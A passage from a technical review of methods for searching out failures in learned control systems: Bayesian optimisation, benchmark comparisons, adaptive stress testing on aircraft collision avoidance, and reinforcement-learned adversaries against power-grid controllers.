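| Margin | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Every trial passes, and none falls between 92 and 94 MW. For the model, let $m$ be the average of these margins (5.8 MW), with $s = 5$ MW, $\ell = 10$ MW and $\beta = 2$.

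At 93 MW, the Gaussian process then predicts a margin of 9.0 MW with a standard deviation of about 0.02 MW. The true margin is −6.5 MW because the controller opens a line there, so the error is more than 15 MW, hundreds of times the predicted standard deviation. The lowest value of $a(x)$ is at 115 MW, which the search has already tried. Software that doesn't allow exact repeats will pick a demand just below 115 MW, which adds no new information, and will do much the same in the next round.

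Random sampling would do better here. The band covers 2 MW of the 25 MW range, so demands drawn uniformly at random from that range would hit it after 12 or 13 trials on average.

The length scale is responsible for the false certainty. At 10 MW, it commits the model to the assumption that demands 2 or 3 MW apart have nearly the same margin. A length scale of 1 MW gives a very different picture:

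| Demand | True margin | $a(x)$ with $\ell = 10$ MW | $a(x)$ with $\ell = 1$ MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 MW | −6.5 | 9.0 | −3.7 |
| 113.6 MW | 2.1 | 2.1 | −5.0 |
| 115 MW | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With the shorter length scale, the search would try about 113.6 MW next. It would still favour heavy demand for a while, but 93 MW is now a serious candidate and the search would eventually try it.

A tester could set a short length scale, but the software usually sets it by fitting the data, and fitting six margins that lie on a straight line tends to give a long one. No single length scale suits the whole range, because the margin changes gently over most of it and jumps at both edges of the band. A short length scale also makes each trial informative only about its immediate surroundings, so with many variables the search becomes as impractical as spacing trials evenly.

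### Many variables and discrete outages

Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit for one established Gaussian-process method at about ten variables. Even the example of one load and two outages exceeds that. In a space with many dimensions, almost every untried point is far from every tried one, so the model's predictions are uncertain nearly everywhere and $a(x)$ gives little guidance. Fitting time also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

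One remedy is TuRBO, which fits the model only inside a *trust region*, a box centred on the best point so far. The box grows when the search finds better points and shrinks when it doesn't. Ramezani and colleagues argue that this also helps when the score has jumps or is flat over large areas, because a smaller box can exclude them. TuRBO helps less when the failure is far from the best point so far. In the four-line grid, the box would shrink around 115 MW, and only a restart elsewhere could find the band.

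A second remedy, πBO, lets the tester supply a guess about where failures are likely. The method multiplies the acquisition function by this guess and reduces its influence with each round, so a wrong guess slows the search but does not block it permanently. Ramezani and colleagues favoured the extremes of each input range, where failures occur in many benchmark problems. A grid engineer would probably guess similarly, but this would be wrong for the four-line grid, where the controller behaves safely at both extremes, 90 and 115 MW.

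If the search identifies outages by line number, the formula for $k$ treats lines 57 and 58 as near neighbours, though the numbering may be arbitrary and the lines may be at opposite ends of the country. Checking only whether two outages involve the same line avoids that mistake, but then testing the loss of line 57 tells the tester almost nothing about losing any other line. The tester could instead measure distance by how strongly one line's loss affects the flow on another. This reflects the physics of the network, but it does not capture a controller that reacts badly to the loss of one particular line. The tester can also fix the outages and search separately over demand and timing for each set of lines, but the number of sets soon becomes unmanageable.

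The outcome also doesn't vary fully smoothly with timing, because an outage one step before the controller switches a line can end differently from the same outage one step later.

### How the methods compare on benchmarks

Ramezani and colleagues compared several kinds of Bayesian optimisation in a study published in an ACM journal in 2025. Trust-region methods beat traditional optimisers on requirements that are hard to violate, but results on easier requirements were less consistent. Each method had up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. On one car-transmission requirement with eight input numbers, standard Bayesian optimisation found a violation in 65% of attempts and all four trust-region variants did so in 100%. On a neural-network controller with twelve input numbers, the standard method succeeded every time, after 283 simulations on average, but the trust-region variants succeeded in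 only 10% to 25% of attempts. A method with no optimiser, which mixes random inputs with extreme ones, also succeeded every time and needed only 83 simulations.

The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition had eight entrants and used ten runs per requirement, each with up to 1,500 simulations. Its systems include a car transmission, an engine's fuel control, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance and a pacemaker. Neural networks control two of the systems, a magnet kept floating at a chosen height and a steam condenser. None of the systems is a power grid or any other coupled infrastructure.

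The line of cars comes closest to a cascading failure, since the search controls only the first car and its braking passes down the line. However, no car drops out and shifts its load to the others, as a tripped power line does. When the search tried to violate the requirement that every gap stay above a minimum, with free inputs, Bayesian optimisation succeeded in all ten runs, after 232 simulations on average. Random sampling succeeded in seven, after an average of 338.

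The main requirement is that the magnet sett.les close to a new target height within about two seconds of the change. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful runs, with the number of successes out of ten in brackets. The 4% tolerance is harder to violate than the 3% one because it allows a larger error.

| Method | 3% tolerance, free inputs | 3% tolerance, fixed inputs | 4% tolerance, free inputs | 4% tolerance, fixed inputs |
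|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38.6 (10) | 277.2 (10) | none | 357.8 (4) |
| Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | 198.3 (10) | 52.9 (10) | not reported | not reported |
| CMA-ES (ForeSee) | 72.9 (10) | 126.6 (10) | 326.1 (9) | 808.8 (5) |
| Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 366.9 (10) | 75.9 (10) | none | none |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | not reported | 158.2 (10) | not reported | 170.1 (10) |

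Bayesian optimisation needed almost ten times as many simulations as random sampling in the first column and about a quarter as many in the second. The second result is weak evidence about the Gaussian process, though, because Ψ-TaLiRo runs 100 trials before using its model to choose any, and at least half of its successes came within those 100. Ψ-TaLiRo also had to split one budget among all of a system's requirements, while the other tools had a full budget for each. ATheNA's figures for the magnet are less certain than the rest because the organisers' validation software did not confirm them.

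Khandait and colleagues declared no winner because no tool was clearly better than all the others. FReaK did not enter in 2026, but in the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, it was the best competition tool on 20 of 21 requirements. One of these was the steam condenser requirement, for which FReaK found a violation in all ten runs, after 45.1 simulations on average. None of the tools tested on the condenser in 2026 found a violation.

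Part-X, a second Bayesian method in Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the inputs into regions and fits a separate model to each, which lets it handle jumps in the score. It also estimates what share of inputs would violate the requirement. For the condenser with free inputs, its 95% interval for that share was zero to zero, although FReaK found counterexamples. Those counterexamples may use a different input format, or the failing share may be too small to register, but a tester who relied on the interval would have missed a real fault. For the magnet with free inputs and the 3% tolerance, Part-X put the share between 48% and 88%. If that were right, one or two random trials would usually be enough to find a violation, but Part-X took 15.2 on average.

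### Language models as the search method

The language-model tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested had the best results on most requirements, but not on most of those with neural controllers. For the magnet with free inputs, it found violations of the 3% requirement in one run out of ten and of the 4% requirement in none. It also failed on the steam condenser. It had only 100 simulations per run, while the competition tools had 1,500, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. On a third magnet requirement, which random sampling never violated with free inputs, it found a violation on the first attempt in every run.

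Much of the tool's strength comes from the names of the quantities. In a test with a smaller model, when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, the tool needed 25.2 simulations on average to push a car over its speed limit, and it failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt included the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. Knowing what a throttle does helps there, but on a grid the same kind of knowledge would probably lead a language model to try heavy demand first, which is safe in the four-line grid.

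In the comparison with the competition tools, the language-model tool never found a violation of two requirements about gear changes. A gear is a whole number, so the score plateaus and then jumps. Outages and switching actions could produce similar plateaus.

GLLMPro, a separate language-model tool in the competition, did better on the magnet. With fixed inputs, it was the only tool to violate the 4% requirement in all ten runs. It needed more than 150 simulations on average for both tolerances, so the other tool's 100-simulation cap may partly explain its poor result. But on one of the gear requirements, GLLMPro took 161 simulations, compared with 47.9 for random sampling.

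Language models are also slow. The larger model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used took about 82 seconds per round on the car problem, which matters little if each simulation takes an hour but is hard to justify if it takes a second. Both tools used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in 2025. Larger models generally did better in the tests by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, so current models may need fewer simulations.

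### Searching a learned copy of the system

A Gaussian process learns only from the score, although each simulation also produces a full record of how the system moved. FReaK uses that record to fit an approximate linear model of the system's behaviour, computes the input that gives the model its lowest score, and tries that input on the real system.

Kötz and colleagues do something similar with nonlinear equations, which they learn from the simulations so far. Of the competition's systems, they tested only the magnet, with a budget of ten simulations per run. Their method found violations of both the 3% and the 4% requirements in all ten runs, after 3.0 and 2.4 simulations on average. It found violations of a third requirement in six of ten runs. In the 2024 competition, FReaK needed 2.0 simulations for the 3% requirement with free inputs and 37.2 with fixed inputs. For the 4% requirement,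 it needed 30.9 with free inputs and 534 with fixed inputs.

Some of that lead may come from faster-changing inputs. Kötz and colleagues let their method change the target height every 0.2 seconds for these two requirements, and the counterexamples it found change the target rapidly. The 2026 competition rules require at least three seconds between jumps, even with free inputs. If the 2024 rules were the same, the method could use disturbances that the other tools could not.

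Kötz and colleagues chose the magnet because it was the only system in the competition with several requirements and no switching between modes of operation. They leave switching systems, which include power grids, for future work.

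## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure

Falsification accepts any counterexample, even one that reveals nothing about the controller, such as the double outage in the four-line grid. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) argues that a tester should look for the most likely failure instead, and presents adaptive stress testing (AST) as a method for finding it.

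AST chooses one disturbance at each step, whereas an optimiser such as CMA-ES chooses them all before the run begins. If losing line 1 brings the grid closer to its limits, AST can try many continuations from that point.

### The search as a decision problem

Lee and colleagues describe the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices in which each affects the situation for the next. An adversary makes the choices, and reinforcement learning improves them.

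| Part | Meaning in AST | In the four-line grid |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | everything needed to continue the run, including the controller's memory | lines in service, demand, current step |
| Action $x$ | the disturbance the adversary picks | which line fails, if any, or the level of demand |
| Transition | the simulator runs the controller and advances one step | load shifts, the controller acts, overloaded lines trip |
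| Reward | a number the adversary receives after each step | see below |

The adversary cannot choose the controller's decisions, so they are part of the transition. The disturbance model gives the probability $p(x \mid s)$ of each disturbance in each state, and AST assumes this probability depends only on the current state. On a real grid, outages cluster during storms, so a tester would have to include the weather in the state.

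The objective is the most-likely-failure task defined earlier, with the probability of the run written as a product over its steps. If $E$ is the set of failure states and $T$ is the step at which the run ends, AST solves

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad s_T \in E.$$

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards and has no direct way to impose the condition that the run must end in failure. Lee and colleagues therefore use a reward with three cases:

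$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the *miss distance*, which measures how close the run came to failing. The robustness score of a passing run can serve as $d$. A tester without such a measure can use a large constant penalty, but then a near miss receives the same penalty as an uneventful run.

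The third case works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The logarithm always increases with its argument, so the failing run with the largest sum of log probabilities also has the largest probability. Each disturbance lowers the adversary's sum by almost nothing if it is almost certain and by a lot if it is rare.

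### The reward on the four-line grid

A named line fails with probability 0.001, whose natural logarithm is −6.9. Demand falls between 92 and 94 MW with probability 0.02, whose logarithm is −3.9. To keep the sums simple, the table treats any demand outside that band as a single event with probability 0.98.

| Run | Log-probability | Miss distance | Total reward, $R_E = 0$ | Total reward, $R_E = 100$ |
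|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 fails, demand falls in the band, the controller opens a line | −10.8 | none | −10.8 | 89.2 |
| Line 1 fails, then line 2 fails at another demand | −13.8 | none | −13.8 | 86.2 |
| Line 1 fails, demand is 115 MW, nothing trips | −6.9 | 1.7 | −8.6 | −8.6 |
| No line fails, demand is 115 MW | about 0 | 11.3 | −11.3 | −11.3 |

The failure caused by the controller is twenty times as likely as the other, so its score is higher by 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. AST would therefore return the run that exposes the controller's mistake.

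Without a bonus, however, the run with the highest total is one that never reaches an overload. It loses one line under heavy demand, which is fairly likely, and its penalty is small because it comes within 1.7 MW of an overload. In this example, any bonus above 2.2 is enough to give a real failure the highest total. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large enough, and how large depends on the units of the miss distance. With margins in kilowatts, the penalty for the near miss would be 1,700 instead of 1.7, and no bonus would be necessary.

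The reward does not distinguish between mild and severe failures. Once the search has found a failure, it only tries to make that failure more likely. If the requirement is that no line may exceed its limit, a brief overload on one line counts as much as a blackout. A tester interested in cascades should define failure by the size of the cascade, for example as the loss of more than a fifth of demand.

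The reward also favours failures that happen early, because every step adds another logarithm. If each five-minute step has a 0.999 probability of passing without an outage, the uneventful steps in a simulated month of 8,640 steps lower the reward by 8.6. That is more than the penalty for a named line failing, so the same fault would rank much higher on the first day than on the last. Starting runs at different points in the month is a simple way to avoid this.

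### Searching a tree of disturbances

Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also known from programs that play Go. The start of the run is the root of the tree, each branch is a disturbance, and each node is the situation that a particular series of disturbances leads to. Every iteration simulates one complete run:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

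$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward that earlier runs collected from that branch onward. $N(s)$ counts visits to the node and $N(s,x)$ counts visits to the branch. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its weight.
2. **Expansion.** When the search reaches a situation not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.
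3. **Rollout.** It finishes the run with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model.
4. **Update.** It uses the run's rewards to adjust $Q$ for every branch it followed.

Demand can take endlessly many values, so a plain tree search could keep adding new branches and never return to a promising one. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new branch only while the node has fewer than

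$$k\,N(s)^{\alpha}$$

of them. With the values Lee and colleagues chose, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

The search also stores the best run found so far, because that run may have come from a rollout, and the tree does not store the disturbances from rollouts. In theory, the result approaches the true optimum as the number of iterations grows, but the best run found after a few thousand iterations may not be optimal.

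### When the simulator hides its state

A tree search must return to earlier situations, which is difficult if it cannot save or read the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with an aircraft collision-avoidance system that they received as a compiled program. They could not access the program's internal state, and a supplier's grid controller might have the same limitation.

They solved it by controlling only the simulator's random seeds. A seed is a number, or a short list of numbers, that sets the starting point of a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so a node in the tree can be represented by the list of seeds that leads to it. To return to a node, the search resets the simulator and replays the list. This takes no extra simulation, because every iteration runs from start to finish anyway.

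The simulator needs commands to reset, to advance one step with a given seed, and to check whether the run has ended. After each step it reports the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that only the system under test is a true black box, since the environment around it must reveal its probabilities. All randomness, including any in the controller's choices, has to come from the seeded generator, or replaying the seeds will not reproduce the run.

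Seeds have a serious drawback for grids because each new seed draws a disturbance from the disturbance model, so rare disturbances are just as rare among the branches of the tree. In the four-line grid, the probability of a line failure in step 1 is 0.004. After 2,000 iterations the root has about 320 branches, and there is more than a one-in-four chance that none of them contains a line failure. Plain random sampling would draw a new first step in each of its 2,000 runs, and about eight of those steps would include a line failure.

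Seed control works better for failures that build up from many small, ordinary disturbances than for failures that begin with one rare outage. If the simulator allows it, a grid tester should let the adversary choose the outage directly and have the simulator return its probability.

### What deep reinforcement learning changes

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) replaced the tree with a neural network. They tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing while an adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the car's sensor errors. At each step, the network takes the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the next disturbance is drawn. Training shifts the mean towards disturbances that earn more reward.

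The network chooses disturbances directly instead of choosing seeds. It can also apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, whereas tree search makes separate estimates for each node. But the network needs access to at least part of the simulator's state.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
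| One pedestrian, starting close to the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues' claim that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps holds for the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43%. Each tree-search figure is the average over 100 searches, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second scenario took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, compared with the network's 800,000.

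The network's advantage is clearer in the quality of the failures it found. Its runs had higher rewards in all three scenarios, which means they were closer to ordinary behaviour, because the reward used distance from the average disturbance as a stand-in for probability. Part of the difference came from small sensor errors in the tree search runs, which lowered the reward without helping to cause the collision. Even with those errors set to zero, tree search scored −71, −15 and −104.

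One seed determines every disturbance in a step, so tree search cannot keep a useful movement by one pedestrian while changing the other's. On a grid, a single seed would set the demand at every substation together with any outages, so the search might find the right outage but be unable to keep it while adjusting demand.

Only the second scenario revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. In the other two, a pedestrian walked into the car's path and was to blame, so the designers had nothing to fix. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of blame. A grid tester could count only failures in which the controller switched a line before the first overload, although this would exclude cases where it should have acted but did not.

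### Near-collisions between aircraft

AST was developed for aircraft. In the 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration was working on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system then in service. Both systems monitor nearby traffic and issue instructions to pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Lee and colleagues first published AST results on ACAS X in 2015 and continued testing prototypes as part of the validation team.

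In the two-aircraft tests, the adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X. The pilots obeyed every instruction, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The sensors were free of noise. A statistical model built from US radar data supplied 100 starting situations and the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

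With 2,000 iterations per situation, the search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100. The other 82 may have had no reachable near-collision, or the search may have missed it. Several of the 18 depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told one of them to climb but before its pilot reacted, so it began its climb from underneath the other. In others, a pilot briefly flew against the instruction before obeying it, or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft.

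Lee and colleagues considered these cases very rare in practice, and some of them even rarer than the model implied. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it issues an instruction, which makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely, but the simulator did not model this effect. AST can only find the failure that is most likely under its disturbance model. The values it reports for aircraft are probability densities, not probabilities, because the manoeuvres are continuous. One near-collision had a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which can be used to rank it against other runs but not to estimate how often such an event would occur.

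Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random sampling by giving both the same computing time on the same laptop, so the extra work of managing the tree counted against tree search. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried. Larger random-sampling studies do find near-collisions, because they cover far more starting situations. One such study, by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used almost six million encounters and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about 0.00017 for a later prototype.

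### Three aircraft with conflicting instructions

The three-aircraft tests ran 1,000 iterations for each of 100 situations and found near-collisions in 25. This result is not comparable with the 18 in the two-aircraft tests, because all three aircraft started heading for the same point.

Some of these near-collisions came from the way the systems coordinate. The ACAS X units on each pair of aircraft exchange messages so that one aircraft goes above and the other below.

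For aircraft A, B and C, this usually works. If A goes above B, B goes above C and A goes above C, then only B receives conflicting messages, since it must climb to avoid C and descend to avoid A. B stays level while A passes above it and C passes below it.

But the pairs can also settle on A above B, B above C and C above A. Each choice works for its own pair, yet no order of the three aircraft satisfies all of them. Two of the eight ways to settle three pairs produce such a loop, and every aircraft then has one message to climb and another to descend. In the runs that AST found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and ACAS X instructed them to follow the same vertical rate, so they kept closing in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

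This can happen without any unit malfunctioning, and no test with two aircraft could reveal it. Under the disturbance model, one such run was also far more likely (density $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$) than a three-aircraft near-collision caused by a lack of room to manoeuvre ($1.0 \times 10^{-16}$). A grid divided among several learned controllers could have a similar fault if neighbouring controllers agree on each shared line separately and their agreements conflict.

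The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem when Lee and colleagues reported it. AST's rediscovery of the fault is still useful evidence about the method, because the search had no information about how the aircraft coordinated. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case, including those from differential AST, a variant that looks for runs in which one system fails and another does not.

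### Later work, and the missing grid studies

Moss and colleagues applied AST to flight-planning software that computes an entire route from a list of waypoints, so there are no intermediate steps at which to test it. Their adversary places the waypoints one at a time and receives its whole reward at the end, when the software runs on the complete list. They report that AST found more failures, and more likely ones, than random sampling or the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts random sampling towards failures. The same approach could test a grid controller that plans a whole day of switching at once.

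Researchers have since applied AST to other kinds of systems. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) mentions its use on autonomous electric ferries and on planners built from language models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, where the disturbances are changes to the prompt.

Sitorus and colleagues trained an adversary in simulation to steer two ships towards a third that had a collision-avoidance system. The adversary chose at most five waypoints for each ship instead of steering continuously, which kept the routes plausible. It caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. Its success in new situations is unknown, and the study did not compare it with random sampling. The avoidance system also had a known weakness in that it could respond to only one ship at a time.

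The adversary's reward penalises abrupt changes of course and encourages interception but, unlike the original AST objective, does not use the probability of each route under a model of real traffic. The collisions the adversary finds are therefore plausible, but not necessarily the most likely.

Giving the adversary memory of its earlier observations made little difference to its average collision rate. Over five training runs each, it caused collisions in an average of 66.8% of situations with memory and 65.2% without it. The results without memory ranged from 58% to 71%, so the gap could easily be chance. Memory did make the results more consistent across runs.

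A more important result for anyone testing learned controllers came when Sitorus and colleagues made the avoidance system turn left instead of right. The adversary's success rate fell from 68% to 19%, then rose to 55% after further training against both versions. Most of the initial drop occurred because the adversary had learned to exploit right turns, not because the system was safer. An operator who retrains a grid controller and tests it with the old adversary could see a similar drop and mistake it for an improvement. Retraining the adversary takes a lot of computation, though. The original training took an average of 5.4 days on 64 processor cores.

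No published study appears to apply AST to cascading failures in a power grid. The method would suit them in one respect if overloaded lines always trip in the simulator. The trips are then consequences and not disturbances, so they don't lower the probability of the run. The probability of a cascade that takes out 20 lines after one outage depends only on that outage and the demand that went with it, so the cascade would rank far above a run that needs several independent outages. If the simulator instead decides at random whether each overloaded line trips, every trip has its own probability, and the reward will be higher for cascades with few uncertain steps.

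## Reinforcement-learned adversaries against power-grid controllers

Grid researchers have also trained adversaries, though usually without the likelihood term that AST includes in its reward. Such an adversary is a second learned policy that observes the grid, chooses disturbances and earns reward when the controller performs badly. All the work described so far in this section used simulated test networks.

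### How an adversary learns

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries against controllers that had done well in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests. The controllers were frozen during this training, so they still reacted to the grid but no longer learned, and they served as part of the simulator in which the adversaries trained.

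The adversary observes the layout of the network, the output of the generators, the demand and the flow on every line. Its only action is to disconnect one line, chosen from a fixed list of about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues left out any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout, because no controller could have responded in time. The adversary can attack only once every 50 steps, about four hours of simulated time, since without that limit it could keep disconnecting lines until any grid failed.

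The adversary's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} C - c_t & \text{while the grid runs} \\ 0 & \text{in a blackout,} \end{cases} \qquad r'_t = -r_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the operating cost at step $t$, which covers energy lost in the lines and changes to generator output. The constant $C$ is large enough to keep $r_t$ positive while the grid runs. The adversary therefore receives a small penalty at every step the grid survives and none after a blackout, so its best strategy is to cause a blackout as early as possible.

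Pan and colleagues trained the adversary with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO makes a choice more likely when it turned out better than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy. They discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward two days ahead counts for only about 0.3% of its full value. The adversary therefore gains little from setting up failures that develop slowly.

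The limit on attacks largely determines what an adversary can reveal. Suppose the adversary may cut one line per run in the four-line grid, and everything else is random. It will learn to cut a line in step 1, because a single cut in step 2 comes after the controller has acted and leaves three lines, which is enough. About one run in 44 then fails, compared with one in 11,000 under random sampling, and the controller's mistake causes seven in eight of those failures. If the adversary may cut two lines, it can black out the town every time by cutting one in each step, but those runs reveal nothing about the controller.

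Tree-search AST returns a single run, whereas a trained adversary is a rule for choosing a disturbance in any state. A tester can use it from thousands of starting points without searching again. The adversary can also time its disturbances. If demand in the four-line grid changed every hour, the adversary could wait until demand was between 92 and 94 MW and then cut a line.

The neural-network version of AST also produces a policy, so the reward is the more important difference. AST penalises improbable disturbances, but Pan and colleagues' adversary can make up to 17 cuts in three days without penalty. Only the limits on which lines it may cut, and how often, keep its behaviour plausible. The share of runs that fail therefore does not indicate how often the grid would fail in service.

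### Contest opponents follow fixed rules

Many Grid2Op benchmarks include an "opponent", but this is usually a fixed rule and not a trained policy. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the one RTE used in a 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnects one of ten lines for four hours. The probability of choosing line $i$ is proportional to

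$$\frac{\rho_i}{\bar{\rho}_i},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the line's current loading ratio and $\bar{\rho}_i$ is its average over time. The rule therefore favours lines that are busier than usual, while dividing by the average spreads the attacks across all ten. Omnes and colleagues did not train an opponent because that would have required reliable and diverse controllers to train it against.

Several controllers were tested with and without this opponent, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing a scenario scores 80. Three entrants from the NeurIPS contest scored between 64 and 74 without the opponent and between 45 and 61 with it. A leading entrant from an earlier contest, which had no opponent, dropped from 58 to 19. This suggests that practice against outages helps, but only one controller from the earlier contest was tested, and its design may have differed in other ways.

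Omnes and colleagues also checked how well the controllers prepared for outages. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and recorded whether another line would overload. One NeurIPS entrant was clearly better prepared than the rest. The other two did about as well as a simple baseline, despite scoring much higher in the contest. Omnes and colleagues suspect these two mostly corrected problems after an outage instead of preparing for one.

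Later benchmarks use similar rules. The opponent in Marchesini and colleagues' RL2Grid disconnects a random line. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses an opponent that picks at random from a fixed set of lines and has to wait between attacks.

Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a much harsher rule on the 14-node grid. Their opponent acts at every step and targets all lines loaded above a threshold, while the grid carries 25% more load than usual. The controller has one policy for ordinary conditions and another that takes over when any line exceeds the threshold. Each run begins with one to five lines lost.

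The controller averaged between 95 and 99 on the study's survival measure. The uncontrolled grid averaged 70 after one initial outage and less than 1 after five. Oddly, the controller did slightly better after five outages than after one. Peter and Korkali compared the controller only with no controller, so the results do not show whether two policies are better than one. The test provides little evidence about cascades, because the grid often failed in a single step and cascades were "exceedingly rare".

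In a side result more relevant to cascades, Peter and Korkali found that a controller trained to minimise the number of cascading failures would often let one catastrophic failure bring down the grid quickly. Fewer lines failed in sequence only because the run ended early. They chose to reward survival instead.

### Contest winners under attack

Pan and colleagues tested two controllers that had won contests in 2020. The KAIST controller had won the contest that did not include an opponent, and the PARL controller had won the NeurIPS contest, which did. Each run lasted at most 864 steps, or three days. The larger grid, which they label "118-bus", is only part of the 118-bus network and has 36 substations and 59 lines.

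The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout. The random adversary chooses each line with equal probability, and the weighted one favours lines with high flows. Like the trained adversary, both can attack every 50 steps.

| Adversary | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, 36-substation grid | PARL, 36-substation grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
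| Weighted random | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Trained | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The random adversary caused most of the loss in survival time. On the larger grid, it cut the KAIST controller's survival from 738 steps to 55, and training the adversary removed only another 20. Random cuts account for 97% of the total loss in that case, 89% for PARL and 72% for KAIST on the smaller grid. Comparing only the first and last rows would greatly overestimate the value of training an adversary.

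The advantage over the weighted rule is even less certain. In a separate set of runs on the larger grid, the original KAIST controller lasted 46 steps against the trained adversary and 44 against the weighted rule. But training made a clear difference against PARL, whose survival fell to 7 steps. Pan and colleagues report that the trained adversary usually needed only one attack to cause a blackout.

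PARL did poorly against random cuts even though it had won a contest that included an opponent. One likely reason is that the contest opponent attacks once a day, while the random adversary in this test can attack almost six times a day. A controller that can handle one outage may not have time to restore a safe layout before the next.

### Transfer between controllers

A tester may have only limited access to the controller under test, so it matters whether an adversary trained on one controller also works on another. Pan and colleagues tested this with KAIST, NANYANG (a third-place controller), and D3QN (a weaker baseline). The table again gives the average number of steps survived.

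| Adversary trained against | Tested on KAIST | Tested on NANYANG | Tested on D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained on KAIST was more effective against NANYANG than the one trained on NANYANG itself. The adversary trained on D3QN was much weaker against KAIST and NANYANG. D3QN survives only 128 steps even without attacks, so an adversary probably learns little from defeating it. A tester who needs a substitute for a supplier's controller should therefore train the adversary on a strong one. Pan and colleagues add that keeping a controller's code secret does not protect it.

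The ranking of the controllers also changed under attack. KAIST lasted much longer than NANYANG in ordinary conditions, but NANYANG lasted longer against adversaries trained on either controller. Pan and colleagues suggest that NANYANG may have benefited from choosing between two policies according to the state of the grid.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that the adversary learns which lines are critical rather than just exploiting one controller's quirks. The adversary is therefore more useful for finding weak points in the grid than for finding a particular controller's mistakes. If the same cut defeats every controller, the grid may have been impossible to save. The study did not test an idle controller under the same attacks, which would have helped to separate harmful actions from outages that would have caused failure anyway.

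### Newer controllers

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 show that sudden outages are still difficult for learned controllers, although the opponents in these tests are not trained adversaries like Pan and colleagues'. In a set of 14-bus tests with an opponent, van der Sar and colleagues' PPO-trained controllers completed no episodes and survived about 5% of the steps. Changing the rule for when a controller returns the grid to its original layout made almost no difference.

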